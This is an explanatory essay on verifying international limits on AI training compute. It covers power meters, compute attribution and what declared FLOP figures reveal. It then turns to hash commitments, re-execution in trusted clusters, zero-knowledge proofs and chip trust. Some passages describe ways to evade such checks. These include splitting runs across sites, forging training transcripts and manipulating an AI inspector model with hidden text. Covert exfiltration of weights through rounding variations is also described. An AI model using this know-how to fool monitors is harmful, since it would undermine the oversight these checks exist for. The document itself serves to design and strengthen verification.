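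The inspectorate can also process the readings on site and take away only the result. At two bytes a reading, a sensor that takes 10 million readings a second produces 1.7 terabytes a day, while one that takes two a second produces about 350 kilobytes. If the result is a yes-or-no answer every five minutes, it comes to 36 bytes a day. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read their devices' logs on site while the facility's owner watches, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also open a random sample of the sensors to check them for hidden functions.

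Neither measure hides the compute schedule. Even a slow meter shows when a large run starts, stops or breaks down. The rhythm in the building's power also shows how long each training step takes, which depends partly on model size and batch size. A rival couldn't work out either from the rhythm alone, but could combine it with other clues. The inspectorate therefore has good reason to withhold raw power records from member states and send them only its findings.

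### Which model did the chips train?

Most proposed limits apply to a model, but meters and classifiers monitor chips. Suppose a company carries out three training runs of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each. If the runs produce three separate models, each model is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the second and third runs instead continue training the weights from the run before, the final model has been trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the limit. The power records could look identical in both cases.

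The runs might also take place in different buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together, and a meter at each site would measure only that site's share. In their study of data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that if a site is allowed to carry out small training runs, their software will detect those too, and it can't identify which run produced a signal or how large the run is.

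Post-training makes the accounting even harder. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. The data centre in the example could reach that limit in less than three hours at full speed, using 0.4% of its monthly capacity. Every outside method of measuring compute has a margin of error larger than 0.4%.

It also isn't always clear what to count. When a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, the model first has to produce the attempts, which look like inference in sensor readings. An agreement could count only the weight updates, or count the attempts too. If it counted both, a classifier that labelled the attempts as inference would understate the total.

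To attribute compute to one model, the inspectorate needs a chain of evidence from inside the company. The developer would declare each job, the weights it started with and the weights it produced. It could identify each weights file with a hash commitment, a secure hash like the one on the EU's form. An approved machine could then check that the declared job turned one file into the other. At this point, a compute limit starts to involve the most valuable secrets.

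Negotiators could avoid that by capping the total chip-hours a company uses for training in a year. This total is easier to measure because nobody has to ask which model used the chips. The cap would also count failed runs and small experiments, so it would have to be higher than a limit on one model, and a company could still use its entire allowance on a single large run.

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction for sites meant only to serve customers. Chips could work in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could easily carry text answers, but not the much larger corrections that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without access to code. A group of 128 chips as fast as those in the example would take about 90 days at full speed to perform 10^24 FLOP, or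 more than seven months at 40% utilisation, which gives inspectors time to notice.

### The six secrets under a compute limit

None of these checks requires a person to read the developer's files. The secret they expose most is the compute schedule, which would harm most developers least if it leaked. The inspectorate needs to know only what the chips have done, so a developer can keep its plans for future runs secret. The inspectorate can count chip-hours without learning the other five secrets, which become relevant mainly when a developer wants credit for its actual utilisation or has to prove how much compute went into one model.

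| Secret | Counting chip-hours | Adding outside sensors | Crediting actual utilisation or totalling one model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not touched | Not touched, as far as published attacks show | Identified by a hash commitment and read only by an approved machine |
| Data mixture | Not touched | Not touched | Number of tokens declared, samples of the data read only by an approved machine |
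| Training code | Not touched, unless the developer declares its number format | Length of each training step may leak | Read only by an approved machine |
| Hyperparameters | Not touched | Batch size may leak in part | Read only by an approved machine |
| Architecture | Not touched | May leak if sensors sample quickly and raw data leaves the site | Read only by an approved machine |
| Compute schedule | Past use declared as chips, sites and dates, and partly seen by inspectors on site | Start, end and interruptions of runs recorded | Declared job by job |

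## What does a declared training compute figure give away?

A declared compute total is far less sensitive than a weights file, because a rival can't use the figure to run or train a model. But training compute depends mainly on model size and the amount of training data, so someone who knows two of these three quantities can estimate the third.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters), and D is the number of tokens it processes during training.

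The six comes from counting operations per parameter. The forward pass takes two, because the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or four, because the chip must calculate both the correction to each parameter and the error to pass back to the previous layer.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula and attribute it to a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan. The Commission offers it only as an approximation for some large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The formula omits the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a network that represents each token with 12,000 numbers, including that computation would roughly double the total for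 a text of 144,000 tokens. Developers usually do most of their pretraining on much shorter texts.

DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to test the rule. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is consistent with the figure of about 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for R1, a model DeepSeek built by training V3 further.

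### From a total to a design

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* uses 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens as sample values. If both described one model, its active parameters would be:

N = C / 6D = (2.4 × 10^25) / (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 267 billion

Both figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 253 billion to 282 billion. If the developer also declares a total of 1.5 trillion parameters, a reader can tell that the model is a mixture of experts that uses about 18% of its parameters for each token.

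A competitor could use the active parameter count to guess how far the developer could cut its prices. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter, so producing each token takes roughly 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP, which the competitor could compare with its own compute per token. It would have learned one important design choice, but it still wouldn't know how the experts are arranged or how the network chooses between them.

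Coarser figures hide the answer quickly. The table shows what a reader could infer about the same model at different levels of precision.

| Training compute | Training tokens | Implied active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 253 billion to 282 billion |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^13 | 100 billion to 278 billion |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | 2 × 10^13 | 67 billion to 1.1 trillion |
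| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Between 10^13 and 10^14 | 17 billion to 1.7 trillion |

The EU form gives national regulators roughly the information in the third row. It also gives the total parameter count, but only as more than 1 trillion, so the model could use less than 7% of its parameters for each token, or all of them.

However, the same regulators receive the compute for a sample inference task to two significant figures. If the task is to generate 100,000 tokens, the form's own example, this model would need about 5.3 × 10^16 FLOP. Dividing that by 100,000 tokens and by two operations per parameter gives 263 billion to 268 billion active parameters, a narrower range than the AI Office could get from the precise training figures. As with the energy figure, one precise number reveals what rounding the others would hide, so negotiators have to choose the precision of all of them together.

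### Where the division goes wrong

For a mixture-of-experts model, an outsider applying the formula has to use the active parameters for N. Using the total of 1.5 trillion in the example would give 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the declared figure. The Commission defines its version of N as total parameters, which works for dense models but not for sparse ones.

Repeated data causes a larger error. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters whose developer trained it 164 times over the same 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. A reader who knew only the compute and the size of the dataset would infer about 410 billion parameters, more than 150 times the true number.

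Synthetic data adds computation that 6ND leaves out. The European Commission wants developers of the most advanced models to count the forward passes that generate private synthetic data, including samples they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in the example are synthetic, the developer kept one in ten of those it generated, and the generating model was the same size as the new one. Generation then raises the total by a third, so the formula gives 267 billion active parameters for a model that has 200 billion.

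Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because producing the model's attempts also takes compute. The Commission doesn't mention these attempts by name, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which seems to include them. If reinforcement learning took half of the declared compute and the token count covered only pretraining, the inferred model size would be twice the true one.

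The definition also depends on how advanced the model is. For less advanced models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the most advanced, it counts nearly all compute intended to improve the model, but excludes exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, safety testing, the training of reward models and calculations repeated to save memory. It also excludes compute used to train a larger model that the developer then distils. A treaty that copied this list would let a developer keep much of its experimental work out of the declared total.

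The Commission also accepts an estimate within 30% of the reported figure. If the developer in the example used that allowance, its true compute could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model's active parameters from 187 billion to 347 billion. A reader may therefore learn very little from the second significant figure on the form.

These complications protect the developer but make the inspector's work harder. An inspectorate could use the formula to check whether a developer's declarations are consistent. For example, the form's sample model size is 73 billion parameters. At that size, one pass over 1.5 × 10^13 tokens would need only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer that declared 2.4 × 10^25 would have to explain the difference. It might have repeated the data or done a lot of reinforcement learning, and saying which would reveal part of its training recipe.

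A compute total reveals almost nothing about the quality of the data, which may matter more than the size of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public datasets and model recipes dating from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Better data made compute 12 times as effective, compared with 3.7 times for better designs and training settings. The example here uses about two million times as much compute as their largest runs, which used 10^19 FLOP, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. Still, two developers could declare the same compute and end up with very different models.

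### From scale to plans

A series of dated declarations can reveal how fast a developer's computing capacity is growing, which a single declaration can't. Suppose a developer reports a 60-day run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP that ended in January and a 90-day run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP that ended in September. If each of its chips completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the first run used about 2,900 chips and the second about 7,700, a 2.7-fold increase in eight months. At that rate of growth, the developer would have around 20,000 chips by the following May and could do a 90-day run of about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

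Readers of the EU form can calculate the average number of chips used by dividing hardware-days by calendar days, without assuming a chip speed. The form's sample figures give about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. Readers can also work out utilisation from chip-hours and compute together.

Release dates follow a pattern too. If both models in the example went on sale ten weeks after pretraining ended, a competitor that learned of a third run ending on 1 March would expect a launch around 10 May.

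Comparing a company's model declarations with its total chip use reveals how the company divides its compute. Suppose inspectors find that a company did 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, and the models it declared account for 3 × 10^25. The other three quarters went to experiments, failed runs and models it hadn't declared. A rival would like to know that ratio. If the rival received the figures every month, it could also see when the experimental share fell, which might mean a final run had started.

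Advance notice is more sensitive than a report after release. Once a model is released, competitors know it exists and can test it. But if a developer gives notice before a 90-day training run and releases the model ten weeks after the run ends, a rival that sees the notice has more than five months to prepare.

The EU's duty to report the most advanced models can apply before training begins. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected developers that were only planning to train such a model to report it within two weeks. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also give its agency advance notice through the approvals it requires. Neither system requires the notice to be shared with other companies.

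### What outsiders can estimate without a declaration

How much a declared figure reveals depends on what rivals already know. If a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can multiply them to estimate the training compute. Some developers publish chip-hours instead. The Commission estimated the compute of one such model from the 370,000 H100 hours its developer reported, and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. Utilisation of 30% would give 4.0 × 10^23 and 60% would give 7.9 × 10^23, so the estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two.

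Estimates for closed models are rougher. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although OpenAI has never published the figure. An outsider may have to work from photographs of a data centre, its power supply and the date on which the model appeared. Suppose these suggest a site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. If the training run used between half and all of the chips for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, it would have used between 7.8 × 10^24 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper figure is nearly seven times the lower one, and the total could be higher still if the developer also used sites nobody had found.

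If a closed developer declared its training compute to two significant figures, its rivals would learn much more than they could work out for themselves. Declaring only a tenfold range would reveal little that a good analyst didn't already suspect.

### What one curve from OpenAI revealed

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 80% would score 0.22. OpenAI measured its loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

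METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the curve two days later by fitting two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability for the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. But METR's ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

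Outsiders inferred much of the company's history from the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI had barely improved its pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that its progress came mostly from post-training. Pretraining then improved again from GPT-5.3. OpenAI also plotted an internal model that performed better than anything it had released, so competitors learned that the model existed and roughly how far ahead it was.

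Others used the curve to date training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), combined it with public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a model known as Spud. The commenter estimated that five to six months separated the pretraining of Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, noted that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, and suggested that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems and then scaled up in quick steps. None of this is confirmed, but a competitor with better sources could date the runs more accurately.

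Anthropic had been more cautious with similar information. For an assessment published on 5 November, it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish a chart of capability scores in which some models had labels such as "Model 4" instead of names, but their dates gave clues to what they were. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user, dprkay, noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and took them to be other versions of those models. dprkay guessed that Model 4 belonged to the Mythos family because of its high score and Anthropic's usual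 release pattern.

The curve is imperfect evidence. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the scores, and that OpenAI concedes its test sample was small. Loss also doesn't capture gains from post-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An inspectorate that monitored only loss would have missed that improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

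OpenAI published anyway. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two leading developers have therefore published information they would normally keep secret, which makes it harder to argue that an inspectorate could never receive it. But each chose what to show and when, and might still object to a permanent duty to report every new model.

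Loss and compute together show how efficiently a developer trains, though not how it achieved its results. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training FLOP, which the company didn't disclose. If a treaty made compute declarations public, rivals could draw that chart. They could then tell which improvements came from more chips and which from better methods, and focus their research or spying on the period when the methods improved.

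### Rounding, bands, delay and yes-or-no answers

All of these remedies hide information from rivals by giving less of it to whoever receives the declaration. Rounding is the mildest, and going from two significant figures to one loses the inspector little information if the developer's estimate may be off by 30% anyway. But the inspector needs precision near a legal limit. A developer that estimated 9 × 10^23 FLOP with a 30% margin might really have used 1.2 × 10^24, which is over the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. The inspectorate would have to ask for better measurements close to the limit or start investigating well below it.

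Wide bands hide much more, but they also make it easier to conceal a second run. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and reports only that it used between 10^23 and 10^24. Inspectors then find that its chips did 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That total fits the band, so they have no reason to ask about the other 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as they would if they had the exact figure. This is a reason to copy the EU's arrangement, giving inspectors exact figures and member states only bands. The inspectorate's staff could still leak the exact figures, but a compute total loses value faster than a training recipe does.

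A developer would give away the least by answering yes or no to whether a model's training compute was below the limit, because rivals wouldn't learn how far below it was. But inspectors couldn't add up these answers, so a company could keep training the same weights in several runs that were each under the limit. If governments later lowered the limit, inspectors wouldn't know which existing models exceeded the new one. They would have to ask again, and repeated answers gradually reveal the number. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions can narrow a figure from a tenfold range to within 2%. A treaty that relied on such answers would need to restrict how many questions inspectors could ask about each model.

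Delaying a report protects a developer's plans better than its designs, because six months later a model's launch date is no longer secret but its active parameter count is the same. Reporting quarterly totals without dates for individual runs would also make releases harder to predict. Delayed reports are good enough for monitoring trends, but not for stopping a prohibited run. Ten thousand chips that each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so a quarterly report might reach the inspectorate long after the developer had finished the model.

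A developer could reveal less by giving the inspectorate advance notice of only the site and a maximum amount of compute. It would write the exact figures and dates in a sealed file and hand over a hash commitment to the file when the run began. If the developer later opened the file, the inspectorate could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The file would need to include a long random number, because a compute figure with two significant figures has only 90 possible values in each order of magnitude, and a rival could otherwise hash every one of them and see which matched. While the file stayed sealed, the inspectorate would have to rely on the maximum, and could meter the site's chips to check whether the run exceeded it.

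## Can a machine check weights, code and data that no person sees?

A developer can commit to a whole training run as it would to a sealed compute figure, by handing over hashes of its weights, code and data during training. A machine that both sides trust later tests a sample of the files behind those hashes. The inspectorate learns whether the sample passed, but its staff never open the files.

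### From commitment to verdict

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a single sentence or 2 terabytes of weights. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that produces the original string.

Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps, and the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model in its current state) every 500 steps. This divides the run into 200 segments, which the two sides could check as follows:

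1. Before training, the developer hands over hashes of its code, its hyperparameters and its training data in order.
2. During training, it hands over a hash of every checkpoint.
3. After the run, the inspectorate picks ten segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer loads the starting checkpoint, the code and the data for those 500 steps into a trusted cluster. The cluster hashes the files and stops if they don't match the commitments.
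5. The cluster repeats the 500 steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. It outputs "pass" or "fail" and erases the files.

The order of these steps matters because the developer has to commit before it knows which segments the inspectorate will pick. If it faked 20 of the 200 segments, ten random picks would catch at least one fake 66% of the time, and 30 picks would catch at least one 97% of the time. A single faked segment would escape ten picks 95% of the time.

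Checking ten segments takes 5% of the compute of the original run. If the original run used 10^25 FLOP, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about two weeks to do the check.

A pass shows that the declared code and data turned one checkpoint into the next. The developer's chips could also have done other work, so the inspectorate would still need the chip-hour accounts.

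### The 2023 scheme and its successors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the original version of this check for AI treaties. Software built into each chip would occasionally copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of the copy. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each hash with a training transcript, meaning the hyperparameters, data and checkpoints of the run that produced it. An isolated trusted cluster would then re-run parts of the training recorded in the transcript.

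Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world with 90% probability. He assumed the world had 10 million chips. Epoch AI's more recent count of 20.2 million would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, assuming the same chip speed.

Shavit adapted the re-run from proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model. A thief who claims a stolen model doesn't know how the owner trained it, but a developer that breaks a treaty knows the real history and may use more compute to forge a transcript than it used for the real training run. Shavit left open the problem of designing a transcript that such a developer can't forge.

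He suggested some ways to make cheating harder. A treaty could require developers to start every model from random numbers generated from a short declared seed, which would stop them from passing off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also commit to the training data in advance, although this is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data as it trains. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

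Two studies published in July 2025 reduced the scheme's dependence on the chips. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for the checks. The commitments could come from security features in existing AI chips or from new equipment on the network. Baker and colleagues treat chip features, network taps and power sensors as separate layers of verification, so that an attacker who defeated one would still face the others. They would combine re-execution with power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. They list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved problem.

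### What has to go into the machine

The cluster cannot re-execute training from a general description like the one on the EU form. It needs the exact architecture, every hyperparameter, the random seed, the training code, the batches of data in order and the checkpoint at the start of the segment. It also needs the optimiser's stored running averages, which determine the next correction to the weights. Five of the six secrets therefore enter the machine, and the dates of the commitments reveal much of the compute schedule.

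Sampling protects the dataset better than it protects the code or the weights. If the inspectorate picks 5% of the segments, about 95% of the training data stays with the developer, though even a small random sample is enough to estimate the proportions of the data mixture. Every segment uses the same code, so checking one segment exposes all of it, and a checkpoint from near the end of the run is almost the finished model.

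The developer is protected mainly because so little information leaves the machine. A thousand pass-or-fail results carry at most 1,000 bits, which is less than the 200-character sentence in the earlier example and a negligible part of a weights file. But hyperparameters are much smaller than weights, so these results could reveal them. A dishonest test program could output "pass" if the learning rate was above a certain value, and repeated tests with different thresholds would reveal the number, as they would with a compute total. The developer therefore needs to examine each test program before it runs.

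### The measured cost of keeping evidence

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built and measured a system of this kind for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It is for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the company won't show. The company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few training steps, and gives the customer hashes of the data that passes between blocks. The customer chooses which blocks to re-run in a protected area of the company's hardware.

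Recording this evidence lengthened fine-tuning by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger blocks slowed training less but took longer to check, about two minutes each for the 14-billion-parameter model compared with 30 seconds for smaller blocks. The company also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

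The amount of checking needed depends on the type of cheating. The team calculated that a customer who checked 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a company that skipped half the training. But if the company altered a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, a customer who checked half the blocks could still miss it half the time.

A treaty would require more secrecy than this system provides. The customer supplies the training data and chooses the hyperparameters, so the system hides only the weights. A developer under inspection would want to hide all three. The experiments also didn't cover pretraining on thousands of chips.

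For data centres that serve customers, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that would hash all the traffic. The developer keeps the traffic, and the inspectorate picks hashes for the developer to reproduce in a verification cluster. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

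The paper's cost figures are estimates, because nobody has built the device. A data centre with 100,000 chips would produce up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic records a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce the storage cost. The inspectorate's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, or about €3.6 million of drives at the same price per petabyte.

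If the device hashed each token separately, an inspector could guess each one as easily as a short compute figure, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. The paper recommends sending tokens in groups of at least ten or hashing many packets together.

### Protected chips and mathematical proofs

The protected area in the fine-tuning experiment is called a trusted execution environment. It runs agreed code and hides the data from the machine's operator. The chip also signs a statement identifying the code, so someone elsewhere can check that it is the agreed code.

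Protected areas have limited memory and can be slow. Jin and colleagues found that training a small image-recognition model entirely inside one took 31 times as long as usual. They therefore train on ordinary chips and use the protected area only for spot checks. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, but that isn't an upper limit, because the protected area never holds the whole model.

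A zero-knowledge proof lets the inspector check a calculation without trusting the developer's chips. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model and writes the whole calculation as a very large system of equations. The inspector's computer then tests the system at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The proof shows that the calculation is correct and reveals nothing else about the weights.

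The largest model with a published proving speed appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that Anthropic's FlashProve system can prove this model's results without revealing the weights, at about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) earlier adapted a DeepSeek model for such proofs.

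In Solberg's own system, proving the output of a 32-billion-parameter model took 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. The overhead of published systems ranges from roughly 10 to 1,000 times, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

Some faster methods protect secrets less well. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cut the developer's work for a 7-billion-parameter model from more than six minutes to a few milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the weights.

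These proofs also work on whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals, so the developer must first convert the model. In tests of FlashProve, the converted model's most likely next token differed from the original's in 6.8% to 9.4% of cases. A treaty would have to accept the converted model as a substitute or require developers to deploy it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a finished model achieves a certain score on questions the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the measured operations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof hides the weights but assumes that the auditor knows the architecture, so a developer with an unusual architecture might prefer a trusted cluster.

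Proving a training run is far harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to finished models, and re-execution is the more realistic way to check training.

### Who vouches for the hardware?

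A chip's signed statement is only as reliable as the company that made the chip and installed its signing key. A Chinese developer would be reluctant to put its weights into a machine full of American-designed chips, and an American developer would object to Huawei's. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so inspecting the chips doesn't fully resolve these concerns.

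The owner could also attack the chip. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat its security features. *OVIG* (2026) cites attacks on AI workloads in trusted hardware and calls a chip's own attestation "important but incomplete".

A hidden function that copies the weights does little harm if the cluster has no outside connection, both sides guard it and only a few bits can leave. But this physical isolation wouldn't stop a rigged chip from reporting a false "pass", so the parties could repeat some checks on chips from each side and investigate any disagreement.

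The other equipment can be simpler than an AI chip. Network taps and sensors can be made with older manufacturing methods, so rival countries could build them together. In the fingerprinting design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter diverts some of the light in an optical fibre, which lets the developer confirm that only hashes reach the inspectorate. Mathematical proofs avoid most of the hardware problem because the inspector can check them on its own computer. Sable's proofs take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one ordinary processor core.

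### When honest results don't match

An honest developer can also fail a re-execution check. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculation affects the answer. With 16-bit numbers, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1, but adding −65,504 and 1 and then 65,504 gives 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same short multiplication produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. Over many training steps, such differences can produce different weights, and even a tiny difference in the weights changes their hash.

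The inspectorate could accept results that nearly match, but a cheat might exploit the tolerance. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, harmful changes to the weights during training were much larger than rounding errors, so a tolerance was safe. But when they checked a model's answers using 16-bit numbers, some harmful changes were small enough to pass. Using 32-bit numbers prevented this, although AI chips process them more slowly.

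A dishonest operator could also hide information in the small variations between answers. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips could secretly send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is the largest remaining leak in that design.

Making the results match exactly would be better. Badash and colleagues worked out how three families of Nvidia chips round numbers, then reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a full re-run would have to reproduce the remaining operations too. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the chip type, software versions and random seed in advance so that a verifier can reproduce a model's answers exactly in a protected environment. DeepSeek has also released software for repeatable results,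 reportedly with little loss of speed.

Pretraining adds a difficulty for a trusted cluster, because the original run may have divided each calculation among thousands of chips and the cluster has far fewer. To get the same result, the cluster would have to add the numbers in the same order, so the developer would also have to supply its method of dividing the work, which is a valuable part of the training code.

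### One building with everyone's secrets

A shared verification centre would receive the training recipes of all the leading developers, a collection that no company or spy agency has today. A successful attack on it could be worse than any theft from a single company. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification could centralise information and power.

The parties could instead build a separate, jointly guarded cluster for each developer, on or near its premises, so that no building would hold more than one company's secrets. The developer would keep its own records, bring in only the files for the chosen segments and watch both sides erase or destroy the drives afterwards. This would cost more and give the parties more hardware to inspect and guard.

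Keeping no files between checks would also limit the loss if the agreement collapsed and a government seized a cluster on its territory. The government would get only the files from a check in progress. Checking a few layers at a time, as in the fine-tuning system, would reduce the loss further because the cluster would never hold a complete model.

### Could an AI model be the inspector?

Re-execution can miss violations, and better hardware won't fix this. If a developer's code secretly trains a second, prohibited model alongside the declared one, an exact re-run will repeat the violation and still match the hashes. To catch this, a person or machine has to work out what the code does. A simple program can search the data for known dangerous sequences or count operations, but it may miss that an innocent-looking function has another purpose.

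Harack and colleagues ask whether automated checks would be enough for an agreement, or whether people would have to review every case or only the ambiguous ones. An AI model inside the trusted cluster could automate more of this work by reading tens of thousands of lines of code and answering from a fixed list, such as "no concern", "prohibited training" or "unclear". The parties could then erase everything it had read.

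However, each side would have to trust the model. If the developer had a copy, it could rewrite its code until the model approved it, or hide text in the data that manipulated the model's judgement. If the inspectorate kept the model secret, the developer couldn't rule out that the model's answers would contain a training secret in coded form. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem with secret tests and suggest researching ways to show that a test does only what its owner claims.

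As in a hash commitment, the developer could commit to its code before learning which models would examine it. Two models, one chosen by each side, could examine the same code, and the cluster would release only their verdicts. A person would review disagreements and unclear cases, so the models' mistakes could expose secrets. If the models wrongly flagged 1% of the 200 segments in the earlier example, a full review of an honest run would expose two segments to human readers. The code is the same throughout the run, so even one of those reviews could reveal a valuable technique.

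### What is ready and what isn't

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. They thought external devices might need only months of focused work, whereas new security features in AI chips would take several years to design, manufacture and install widely. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats will be able to get around the technical methods until research advances, but note that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner.

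| Method | State in late 2026 | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Ready to use | Proving that the hashed files are the ones the chips used |
| Spot checks of fine-tuning | Working software, tested on up to 14 billion parameters | Hiding data and hyperparameters as well as weights |
| Re-execution of frontier pretraining | Proposed | Exact repeatability and transcripts that developers can't forge |
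| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output | Working for a 400.7-billion-parameter model | Lower cost and agreement on converted models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Far too slow for frontier models | Very large gains in speed |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Detailed design using parts already on sale | Building the device and letting experts attack it |
| Trusted cluster shared by rival states | Proposed | Joint construction, chip checks and physical security |

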